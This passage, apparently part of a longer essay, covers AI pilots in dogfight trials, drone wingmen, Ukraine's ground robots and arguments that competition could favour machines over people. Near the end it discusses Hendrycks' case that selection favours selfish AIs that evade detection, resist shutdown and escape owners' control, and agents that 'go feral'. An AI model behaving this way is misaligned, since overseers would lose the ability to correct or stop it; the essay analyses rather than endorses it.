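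Hanson's case for peace is weaker for trained models than for ems. Ems would remember human lives and might have human friends, and investors could choose to copy people with long records of good behaviour. A trained model has no such past, so its developer has to infer its aims from its training and its conduct in tests. But developers can retrain a model far more freely than Hanson thought anyone could alter an em. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson extends his advice about integration to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. Today's models are company property, the status he warned against giving ems. If future models have aims of their own, whether people keep their property will depend less on shared courts and friendships than on whether developers can shape those aims and detect when they have failed to.

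## AI pilots against fighter pilots

Moravec expected societies that refused intelligent machines to lose to their rivals in war as well as in trade. Air combat is a good test of the military claim because, since 2019, engineers have taken one difficult skill, dogfighting, from simulation to real jets. In a dogfight, two pilots fight at close range, each manoeuvring to point a gun at the other.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

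In 2019 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, chose eight teams to write programs that could fly a simulated F-16 fighter in one-on-one gunfights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the final in August 2020. A program from Heron Systems, a small American company, beat Lockheed Martin's program 16–4 and then won all five fights against a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who had flown F-16s for over 2,000 hours and graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one unusually good program.

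Both companies used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that Heron's program, Falco, learned from at least four billion examples over about five weeks. It trained against a league of 102 other programs with different designs and rewards, which made it less likely to learn tricks that work against only one opponent.

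The organisers trained their own strongest practice opponent in a similar way, by self-play. The newest version fights older copies of itself, and meets the stronger ones more often. Once it wins often enough, the system stores a copy of it as another opponent and makes the task harder. The process then repeats without any human examples.

The simulator gave rewards only for damaging the opponent, so a beginner that never got its nose on target would have had no rewards to learn from. Lockheed therefore added smaller rewards for turning towards the enemy and approaching from behind, and penalties for flying too low. DeMay and colleagues warn that such additions can encourage unintended behaviour.

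### Rules that favoured the programs

The simulator gave each program its opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor errors. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated on the event, pointed out that this never happens in real combat (Aviation Today, 2020). Banger's headset displayed similar information, but he had to read it while flying.

The gun was also unrealistic. Nobody fired bullets or had to decide when to shoot. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet ahead and within one degree of where its nose pointed. At a distance of *d* feet, the rate was

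damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

so an aircraft did damage two and a half times as fast at 500 feet as at 2,000. At 1,000 feet the target zone was only about 35 feet wide, roughly the wingspan of an F-16. This rewarded a very steady aim. Heron's developers told Aviation Week that Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to do so fifty times. Falco had to plan a smooth path about three seconds ahead, which kept its nose on target while its opponents' noses wobbled.

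In training, American pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or fire from nearly head-on. The simulation did not apply these rules, and both sides routinely broke them, but Banger said that years of following them had made him reluctant to fly that way. Falco won mainly with early head-on attacks. Air forces wouldn't apply training rules in a war, so part of Falco's advantage is real, though a head-on pass at such short range could destroy both aircraft.

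Some conditions helped the human. Banger sat in a chair and felt none of the forces of a real dogfight. He could also learn between rounds, which Falco could not do. Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he survived longer each time. In the last round he took the fight down towards the simulation's 1,000-foot floor. This was sensible because earlier versions of Heron's program had hit the floor in almost half of their defensive fights, but the company had since fixed the problem.

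The programs could be fragile in ways that pilots are not. Pope and colleagues found that different graphics chips rounded numbers differently, by about one part in a million. At fifty decisions a second, those errors built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimals, but a real aircraft has much larger errors in its sensors and controls.

### Dogfights in a real jet

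AI programs first flew a real fighter in December 2022. The aircraft was the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force's Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its first opponents were simulated. In September 2023 it flew for two weeks against a real F-16 with a human pilot, sometimes starting from a disadvantage, according to Defense News.

In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the team made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights.

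The Air Force did not say who won. Officials told Defense News that they had wanted to show they could test the programs safely. Unlike the 2020 programs, these had learned to follow safety and combat training rules, including collision avoidance and clear avenues of fire (DefenseScoop, 2024). The flights are therefore good evidence that AI can fly a fighter aggressively without crashing it. But neither they nor the 5–0 score, which came from a simulation, establishes that AI can beat a good pilot in a real aircraft.

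### Missiles, sensors and ordinary F-16s

Lockheed announced in February 2026 that an AI aboard the X-62A had evaded a simulated missile without help from the pilot. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the flights took place in late 2025. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) adds that training took hours and used billions of simulated missions. The engineers could reproduce the aircraft's behaviour in simulation, correct the program and return it to the aircraft within hours.

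Tests in April 2026 addressed part of the perfect-information problem. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a T-38, a real training jet, and the AI used the sensor's data to fly into position for an attack. The AI made 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Infrared sensors measure an aircraft's direction much better than its distance, so the AI had worse information than Falco had. But an intercept is easier than a dogfight, because it ends once the attacker is in position.

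In June 2026 AI was also flying a more ordinary F-16, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA (2026) says engineers added a kit to the jet without changing its core software, and the pilot can use a switch to hand control to the AI and take it back. The agency plans to use these jets to test battles between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said "many hard questions remain" about how AI would perform in the confusion of a real war.

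### Drone wingmen

The US Air Force is now buying jets with no cockpit. These drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, fly alongside crewed fighters and can choose many of their own manoeuvres. The first two types are Anduril's Fury and General Atomics' Vengeance.

Both companies won production contracts in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). The goal then was more than 150 drones by the end of the decade, and the Pentagon asked for 996.5 million dollars for the programme in fiscal 2027, plus 150 million for advance purchases. By September the Air Force wanted at least 500 drones by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026).

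The Fury fired a real air-to-air missile at a digital target in July, and the Vengeance did the same in November. Drones of this kind also flew in formation for the first time and practised attacking aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The Fury and the Vengeance are both due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026. None of this is combat experience, but the drones have moved from research to production.

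### The case for removing the pilot

A pilot's body limits how hard an aircraft can turn. In a 9 g turn, everything in the cockpit weighs nine times as much as usual, including the pilot's blood. The heart pumps blood at an average pressure of about 100 millimetres of mercury, and lifting it 30 centimetres to the brain takes about 23 millimetres of that at 1 g. At a little over 4 g, lifting the blood would take all of that pressure, and an unprotected pilot would soon black out. Trained pilots can briefly withstand about 9 g by wearing inflatable trousers and tensing their muscles.

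An aircraft takes a time of π*v*/*a* to reverse direction, where *v* is its speed and *a* its sideways acceleration. At 250 metres a second, a half-turn takes about 9 seconds at 9 g and a little over 5 at 15 g. A drone could in principle make the faster turn, but it would need wings strong enough to carry 15 times its weight, and the extra drag would slow it down. It still could not rely on out-turning modern air-to-air missiles, which can pull more than 30 g. Falco stayed within the F-16's normal limits, so its victory did not depend on this advantage.

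Faster reactions helped Falco, though less than some accounts suggest, and its steady aim was probably more important. Air Force Magazine credits it with adjustments on a "nanosecond level", but Falco made ten adjustments a second, or one every 100 million nanoseconds. People usually take about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and longer if they have to choose what to do, so Falco was a few times faster.

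Training costs favour software more clearly. The research organisation RAND estimated in 2019 that training a new F-16 pilot cost about 5.6 million dollars. Developing and testing an AI pilot is expensive too, but once it works, the Air Force can copy it into every aircraft of the same type for almost nothing, as investors do with a lawyer in Hanson's scenario. Human pilots must also fly in peacetime to stay in practice.

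Commanders can also take greater risks when no pilot will die or be captured. Banger told Aviation Week that he would "love to have" an autonomous aircraft take the dangerous head-on shot. Cost still limits those risks, because a drone wingman is too expensive to lose on every mission. In 2024 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, expected one to cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35.

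### What pilots and commanders still do

AI has taken over more of the flying than of any other part of the pilot's job. The X-62A and the F-16s at Eglin carry pilots who can take over, and people set the limits within which the AI flies. The production drones have nobody aboard, so people have to supervise them from elsewhere. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that in October 2026 an airborne F-22 pilot told a Fury drone what to achieve and left the details to its software.

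Permission to fire is a separate decision. Commanders could require a human to approve each shot, have a human supervise and step in if needed, or let the aircraft fire without human involvement. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. A drone that had to wait for approval would be of little use if the enemy jammed its radio link, so commanders have a reason to give drones more authority to fire.

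So far, AI is a long way from displacing fighter pilots. DeMay and colleagues wrote that the aim was to put AI alongside pilots, not to replace them. An air force could still end up with far fewer pilots if each commanded several drones, and each would then control more firepower than a pilot does now.

### From winning a dogfight to winning a war

Tim Grayson, a DARPA director, told Aviation Week in 2020 that his agency had picked dogfighting because it is "a closed-world problem". The rules are fixed, there is one opponent, and the winner is obvious within minutes, so a program can practise billions of times. He thought machines were still a long way from managing a whole battle. Pilots in a war have to work out which aircraft are hostile, decide whether a target is a decoy and save enough fuel and missiles for later. They also try to shoot from so far away that a dogfight never starts.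 The 2026 tests beyond visual range begin to address these problems, but training in simulation is less reliable there because the simulation's designers have to guess how an enemy will jam, hide and deceive.

Even a large advantage in skill can matter less than numbers. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battle in which every unit can attack any enemy unit. Two sides are evenly matched when

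*a* · *A*² = *b* · *B*²

where *A* and *B* are the numbers of aircraft on each side, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which each aircraft destroys enemies. A hundred aircraft would have to be four times as effective individually to match two hundred. If a drone costs a third as much as a fighter, the same money buys three times as many, and each drone needs only a ninth of a fighter's effectiveness for the two forces to be equal.

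In real air battles, aircraft rarely all fight at once, and the model leaves out the cost of missiles, fuel and bases, which a larger fleet needs more of. Still, the model suggests that AI pilots may change air warfare more by making aircraft cheap and numerous than by outflying people. In that case, the advantage would go to countries that could build and supply the most drones, and would shrink once their rivals had similar software. Air power alone also rarely decides a war, because an air force can destroy an army's supplies but cannot occupy a town.

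## Ground robots in place of infantry in Ukraine

In Ukraine, robots now do a growing part of the work that supports infantry in holding ground. Most are small wheeled or tracked vehicles that a soldier drives by video link from a safer place. Ukrainian units completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions with them in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to *Robots at work* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. In November they completed 31,769, or about one every 80 seconds, according to УНН's *Понад 200 тисяч місій за 11 місяців* (2026).

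### How aerial drones closed the last kilometres

Ukraine uses ground robots largely because of Russia's first-person-view (FPV) drones. These are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, usually to crash them into a target with explosives on board. According to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026), Russia flies so many of them near the front that ordinary vehicles can no longer bring supplies, rotate troops or collect the wounded there. Soldiers call this strip the kill zone.

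Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, describes how supplies used to reach soldiers at the front. Trucks unloaded well behind the front, pickups and then motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles took the cargo further, and soldiers carried it the last stretch on foot. Each transfer made the loads smaller and created a pattern of movement that Russian observers could notice. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Drones also increased the amount to be carried, because scattered, dug-in units need more batteries, jamming equipment and building materials.

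A robot crosses this ground no faster than a person. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot called Bizon took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 kilometres away, averaging 2 kilometres an hour over the round trip. An FPV drone hit the robot and its operators briefly lost contact with it, but the soldier survived. Using the robot meant that no stretcher team had to make the trip. Heavy aerial drones avoid crossing the ground, and they already deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most exposed positions.

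### What the monthly counts measure

The figures for September and October come from 24 Kanal's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026). The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| Month of 2026 | Missions | Change from previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | +6% |
| March | 9,072 | +14% |
| April | 11,028 | +22% |
| May | 14,059 | +27% |
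| June | 16,664 | +19% |
| July | 19,940 | +20% |
| August | 25,143 | +26% |
| September | 28,491 | +13% |
| October | 31,398 | +10% |
| November | 31,769 | +1% |

All these numbers come from the Ukrainian government, which takes them from Delta, the software its army uses to plan and track operations. Units earn "e-points" for each successful mission and can spend them on robots, drones and jamming equipment in an online military shop, so they have a good reason to log every trip. The scheme was also new when the series began. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) reports that 82 units joined and Delta verified 4,300 missions in two weeks of December 2025.

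Some of the early growth may therefore be better reporting. Bidochko writes that the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. That works out at 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the growth came from robots spreading to more units, or from more units logging their missions. Still, the increase is too large to be mainly the result of better reporting. By August the government had ordered more than 22,000 ground robots since the start of the year, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine.

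Growth slowed sharply in the autumn, with the daily rate rising by only about 5 percent from October to November. Mud, losses or the small number of units still without robots could each explain this.

The e-points also direct equipment to the units that already use it most. This resembles, on a small scale, the selection that Hendrycks expects from competition, except that officials designed the rules and can change them.

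### Why commanders accept losing six robots

One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His comrades lost six robots trying to bring him out. The seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. Bidochko takes the story from the Ukrainian military's news agency, so it is one side's account. She argues that losing six machines was justifiable when the alternative was to send one rescue team after another over the same ground.

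Even counting only money, losing six robots costs Ukraine less than losing one soldier. Ukrainian soldiers had received 1,028 robots worth 11.7 million dollars through one official marketplace by mid-May, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026). They averaged about 11,400 dollars each, or 68,000 for six. In 2022 Ukraine introduced a payment of 15 million hryvnias to the family of each soldier killed, about 330,000 dollars at the current exchange rate.

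The same reasoning applies to routine deliveries. If a robot costs *C* and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and every failure destroys the robot, then on average

cost of robots lost per successful delivery = *C* · (1 − *s*) / *s*

At a success rate of 90 percent, this comes to about 1,300 dollars. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five. At that rate, each successful delivery loses four robots on average, worth about 46,000 dollars, plus their cargo. No commander could keep sending people at those odds, but one might pay that much to evacuate a wounded soldier or deliver ammunition that a position can't do without, though probably not to deliver a routine load of water.

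Ukraine also has few people to send. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that front-line units are often at 50 to 60 percent of full strength, and that in some sectors no more than 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Analysts put the overall shortage at 300,000. Many robots are therefore doing work that the army had nobody to do, and Ukraine's generals would welcome more infantry as well as more robots. Farmers, by contrast, got rid of working horses because tractors were cheaper.

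Losses can still become too high. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026), a commander says that robots near the city of Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15. At 11,400 dollars a robot, that raises the cost of a mission from 760–950 dollars to 2,850–3,800 dollars. Armies can afford this, but factories may not keep up. If robots everywhere lasted only three or four missions, November's missions would have used up 8,000 to 10,600 robots, while the government ordered about 22,000 in the first eight months of the year.

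Adding armour makes a robot heavier, hotter and more expensive, and the heat helps enemy drones find it. Bidochko reports that Ukraine has mostly chosen light machines that it can replace quickly. The head of Tencore, which makes ground robots, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day.

### Robots that fight

Ground robots in Ukraine are rarely used for combat. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion devoted to ground robots, about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. By September 2026, Ukrainian soldiers had carried out "dozens" of assault missions with robots, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, compared with about 112,000 supply and evacuation missions that year.

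Armed robots seem to do best in defence. The Lowy Institute cites a report that one with a machine gun held a position for about 45 days. A robot can watch a field without sleep, food or fear, and it can't reveal its position under interrogation. But it can't restock its own ammunition or replace its own batteries, so people or other machines still had to supply it. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot near Lyman, probably the first surrender of this kind.

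Attacking is harder, because the robot has to cross unfamiliar ground while the enemy watches. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, writes in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026) that the ground robots watched the enemy, cleared mines and fired machine guns, but that every vehicle needed a human operator. In April 2026 Ukraine announced that it had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, which Euromaidan Press describes as a first. The 45-day defence and the April capture both rest on Ukrainian accounts.

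Later attacks used other methods. In May a brigade sent three robots against a Russian shelter. One drew the defenders' attention while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives. In July an unmanned boat put an armed robot ashore on the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea where Ukrainian commandos had landed two years earlier. In September Ukrainian bomber drones dropped ground robots behind Russian lines, according to *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots behind Russian lines* (Udinmwen, 2026).

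The largest robot assault so far took place near Lyman, and news of it appeared in early November. 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) gives the fullest account. Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 ground robots against a Russian motor rifle division near the Chornyi Zherebets river. Eighteen carried two AT4 anti-tank launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers for suppressing fire, and eight carried explosives to detonate in the trenches. No Ukrainian infantry took part. Russian forces stopped the robots with FPV drones and air-dropped bombs.

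Much of this comes from the defenders. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes the number of robots, their weapons and the result to Russian channels on Telegram, a messaging service. Video of the fighting leaves little doubt that an assault took place, but the account of its outcome depends on Russian claims. The Russian channels had an obvious motive to report a victory, and perhaps also to exaggerate the force that their side had beaten. However, Axe (2026), who writes for a Ukrainian outlet, accepts in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the Russian drones won. 24 Kanal's headline calls the assault the first in history to use only robots, which is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian announcement in April.

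The 18 main attack robots had 36 single-shot AT4s between them and were unarmed once they had fired them. If they had reached the trenches, somebody would still have had to search the dugouts and stay there. But the failure was cheap. At the average price above, 28 robots cost about 320,000 dollars without their weapons, roughly what Ukraine pays the family of one dead soldier. Axe expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. That is reasonable on cost, but Russia can also build more FPV drones, which are usually much cheaper than the robots they destroy.

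### Who drives and who shoots

Operators control almost all these robots remotely. Bidochko cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most of those sold as autonomous follow a preset route or steer round simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions.

Each extra robot therefore generally needs another operator. Trips take hours because these vehicles rarely exceed 15 kilometres an hour. One Ukrainian unit drove a single Termit robot for 88.5 hours in a month to complete 18 trips, almost five hours each. If that was typical, November's 31,769 missions took about 156,000 hours of driving, or 200 hours each for some 800 operators. The total number of people involved must be several times larger, because units also need mechanics, loaders and pilots for the aerial drones that relay the signal.

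Even so, robots save labour as well as lives. The 3rd Assault Brigade says its robots delivered 300 tonnes in January 2026, up from 30 a year earlier. Soldiers carrying 20 kilograms at a time would have needed 15,000 trips to move that much.

Targeting is partly automated. The Ukrainian company DevDroid sells software that uses several cameras, including thermal ones, to help operators spot people and movement from further away. The robot that landed on the Kinburn Spit also had AI-assisted targeting. These systems do some of the searching and aiming, but people still decide whether to attack. UNITED24 Media describes a robot with a gun turret as "a remotely operated assault unit".

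Jamming, distance and terrain make this arrangement difficult. Many early robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the kill zone. Hills and vegetation block signals to a ground vehicle more than to an aircraft. Crews switch between radio, fibre-optic cable, relay drones and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, but each has a weakness. A cable can't be jammed but can snag or break, and Starlink often can't carry continuous video from the robot even without interference. Since mid-2026 Russia has used new jammers against the frequencies that Ukraine's Starlink terminals need. When the operator loses the video, the robot may get stuck in a crater or stop on an open road.

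Jamming makes autonomy more useful, so Ukraine is prioritising robots that can find their way without GPS, recognise hazards, and either continue or drive home when they lose contact. Automatic driving would also let one person supervise several robots, which matters to an army this short of people. None of these functions requires a robot to choose whom to shoot, but jamming gives commanders a reason to let armed robots fire without permission, just as it does with drone wingmen.

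### Fewer soldiers forward

Robots are already replacing many of the soldiers who carry loads and evacuate casualties. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now do all its evacuations of dead and wounded soldiers from the battlefield. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a unit of armed robots, told reporters that robots replaced about 6,000 infantry during Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive near Lyman in September and October 2026. This figure may be about right if it counts porters and stretcher-bearers for a whole corps, but it is very unlikely to mean 6,000 soldiers in trenches, because combat is such a small share of the robots' work.

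The Lowy Institute concludes that "none of this means robots are replacing infantry," because soldiers still have to clear trenches and buildings and hold what they take. The larger robot assaults of 2026 came after this was written, but have not refuted it. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, thinks units that make full use of robots could need up to 30 percent fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 percent fewer. His forecast is an optimistic one, since his corps is probably the most enthusiastic user of ground robots in Ukraine.

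The evidence that better-equipped armies win is weaker. Ukraine retook more than 176 square kilometres in Operation Vivaldi, according to 24 Kanal, and robots helped. But Ryan describes them as working alongside infantry and conventional weapons, so nobody can say how much of the gain was due to the robots. Russia also uses ground robots, and *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, reports that Ukrainian drones hit more than 3,000 of them between January and mid-September. Bidochko judges that Russia runs far fewer ground-robot missions than Ukraine, but Russia's aerial drones made the kill zone so deadly for Ukrainian soldiers. The war does suggest that an army which refused such machines would lose more soldiers. It has not shown that the side with more ground robots wins, and Ukraine needs more of them partly because Russia has more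 men.

Robots have moved people back from the front but have hardly begun to displace them as decision-makers. Officers choose the missions, and operators drive the vehicles and fire the guns. Officers in the Third Army Corps say junior commanders have more freedom than before, because a shared live picture of the battlefield lets them coordinate units directly instead of waiting for approval from above.

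## Whether firms and states could refuse machines that compete better

Ukraine's army is adopting ground robots because it would lose more soldiers without them. Moravec claimed, much more broadly, that no society could refuse machines that compete better than people without putting itself at a serious disadvantage. If he was right, machines could displace humans even if almost nobody wanted them to.

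### What a refusal would cost

Moravec thought that if the United States stopped developing technology while other countries carried on, it would soon fall to Soviet arms or to "the economic success of its trading partners". The ideals that had led Americans to stop would then matter no more to the world than the opinions of religious cults. If all of humanity stopped together, there would be no rivals to fear, but he expected humanity to die out. Sooner or later it would face a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster that only a more capable civilisation could survive.

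How soon a country would fall behind depends on how much faster its rivals grow. If it grows by 2 percent a year and a rival of equal size grows by 5, the rival's economy will be twice as large after 24 years. In Hanson's 2001 model, an economy grows by 4.3 percent a year without intelligent machines and 45 percent with them. If only the rival used the machines, its economy would be twice as large after about two years and ten times as large after about seven. A government that had refused them might then have only one term of office to reconsider, instead of decades.

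A country can also fall behind without being defeated. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy would suggest. A country can also grow richer by trading with faster-growing neighbours while its share of world output shrinks. Its ideals would lose influence abroad but could survive at home if nobody invaded and its citizens did not vote for what their neighbours had. Moravec's argument is therefore stronger for armies and for companies in competitive markets than for whole societies. He was also describing a halt to all technology, and a country that refused only certain machines would give up less.

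### Farming, and three ways to escape competition

Assadi's main precedent is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After thousands of years almost everyone was a farmer, although early farmers were worse fed and had more disease. Nobody chose this result, and nobody at the time could have organised the world to prevent it. Assadi considers this reading of the evidence plausible but not settled.

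He identifies three things that could stop competition from deciding the future in the same way. One is a world government, which could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people dislike. States have grown larger over history, but none has ever ruled everyone. A world government could form by agreement or by conquest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. A similar leap by a country that already had 15 percent, as China and the United States roughly do, could make it strong enough to conquer the rest of the world.

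Strong coordination could achieve the same without a single ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. States find this harder, partly because they hide their strengths from each other and partly because they can't guarantee that they will keep an agreement later. Suppose two states agree that one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so they give it 60 percent of a disputed territory. That state is now stronger and can demand the rest.

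Jointly built machines might one day enforce such agreements, but each side would have to trust the other's engineers. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The winning program would have accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling fakes.

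The remaining possibility is that a strong defensive advantage would let a society ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. Nuclear weapons may similarly protect some countries from invasion today, though not from economic competition.

### Assadi's lower bound

Assadi turns these conditions into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future:

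P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

He does not recommend any numbers. Invented values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 multiply to 0.21, so anyone who accepted them would have to put the chance at 21 percent or more. The chance could be higher because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The figure assumes that humans survive and keep control of their AIs until then. A 10 percent chance that they do not would lower it to about 19 percent.

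The calculation also assumes that competition is certain to decide the future if all three protections are missing. If the chance were only 80 percent, the 21 percent would become about 17. Rich societies often pass up an advantage, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Assadi gives the example that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and more of it would probably help their economies. He suspects that this freedom is temporary. Growth in income per person must eventually stop, and population could then catch up. Once technology stopped changing, the most competitive practices would also have time to spread everywhere. This worry is reasonable for the distant future but has little bearing on the next few decades.

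Assadi concludes that people can dismiss an evolutionary future only if they are very confident that at least one protection will exist. They can be less confident in each one. Someone who gave each of the three protections a 63 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones had failed, would get a lower bound of only 5 percent (0.37³) on the chance of an evolutionary future. But the deep distrust that could prevent a world government would also make treaties harder, so 63 percent may be too high for coordination.

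### Why selfish agents might spread

Assadi leaves open what competition would favour. Hendrycks argues that it would favour selfish AIs, starting from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). AI development seems to meet all three, since companies adapt models to different jobs, build new models from old ones and imitate whatever sells.

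Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own kind at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He argues that an agent that must only avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will generally do better. An agent that is hard to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. He doubts that the reasons animals help each other would lead AIs to help people. Animals return favours, but humans would have little to offer a far more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI's closest relatives are other AIs.

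A small advantage is enough if nothing opposes it. Suppose that 1 percent of agents are selfish and that they leave 1.1 copies for every copy an honest agent leaves. They will make up half the population after 49 generations and 99 percent after 97. With one generation a week, that takes less than two years. Now suppose that owners find and remove a fraction *d* of the selfish agents in each generation:

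relative growth of selfish agents = 1.1 × (1 − *d*)

If *d* is above about 9 percent, selfish agents become rarer, so owners only have to catch enough of them to cancel their advantage. If selfish agents spread twice as fast as honest ones, owners would have to remove half of them in every generation, which would be harder if the agents were good at hiding.

Competition can also weaken the owners' efforts to keep control of their AIs. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their AIs if they give them more autonomy, but are certain to lose the war if they refuse and the enemy does not. Many would take the risk. If both sides did so and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19 percent (1 − 0.9²), and neither would have gained an advantage. Both would be better off with a treaty they could trust, one of the remedies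 Hendrycks recommends.

### Breeders and their animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders get rid of dogs that attack people, so selection has made many breeds meek and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and developers still decide which models to build, copy and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

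The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power, could be very dangerous. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry considers the worry about natural selection better founded than the more familiar argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. The two philosophers also concede that a domesticated AI need not be safe, since armies may want lethal AIs just as some breeders want vicious dogs.

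A stronger objection to the comparison is that developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which could help an AI evade them. Farmers have selected animals for traits that don't affect human control, such as more wool. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. Even breeders could lose control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The breeder analogy is reassuring only if methods of supervision improve about as fast as the AIs do.

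In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested what selection does to AI agents when nobody chooses them by hand. They gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a copy of one of the most profitable agents, after an AI had reworded the instructions. They repeated the experiment ten times for each set of rules.

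In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In another market agents paid one unit for each token they wrote and nothing for mistakes. Their answers shrank by about half, and accuracy fell to 10 percent because the model did sums better when it wrote out more of its working. The agents knew nothing about the payment rules and never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not have been scheming. When the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. That rise might be chance, but the rewording may explain part of the rise in the first market.

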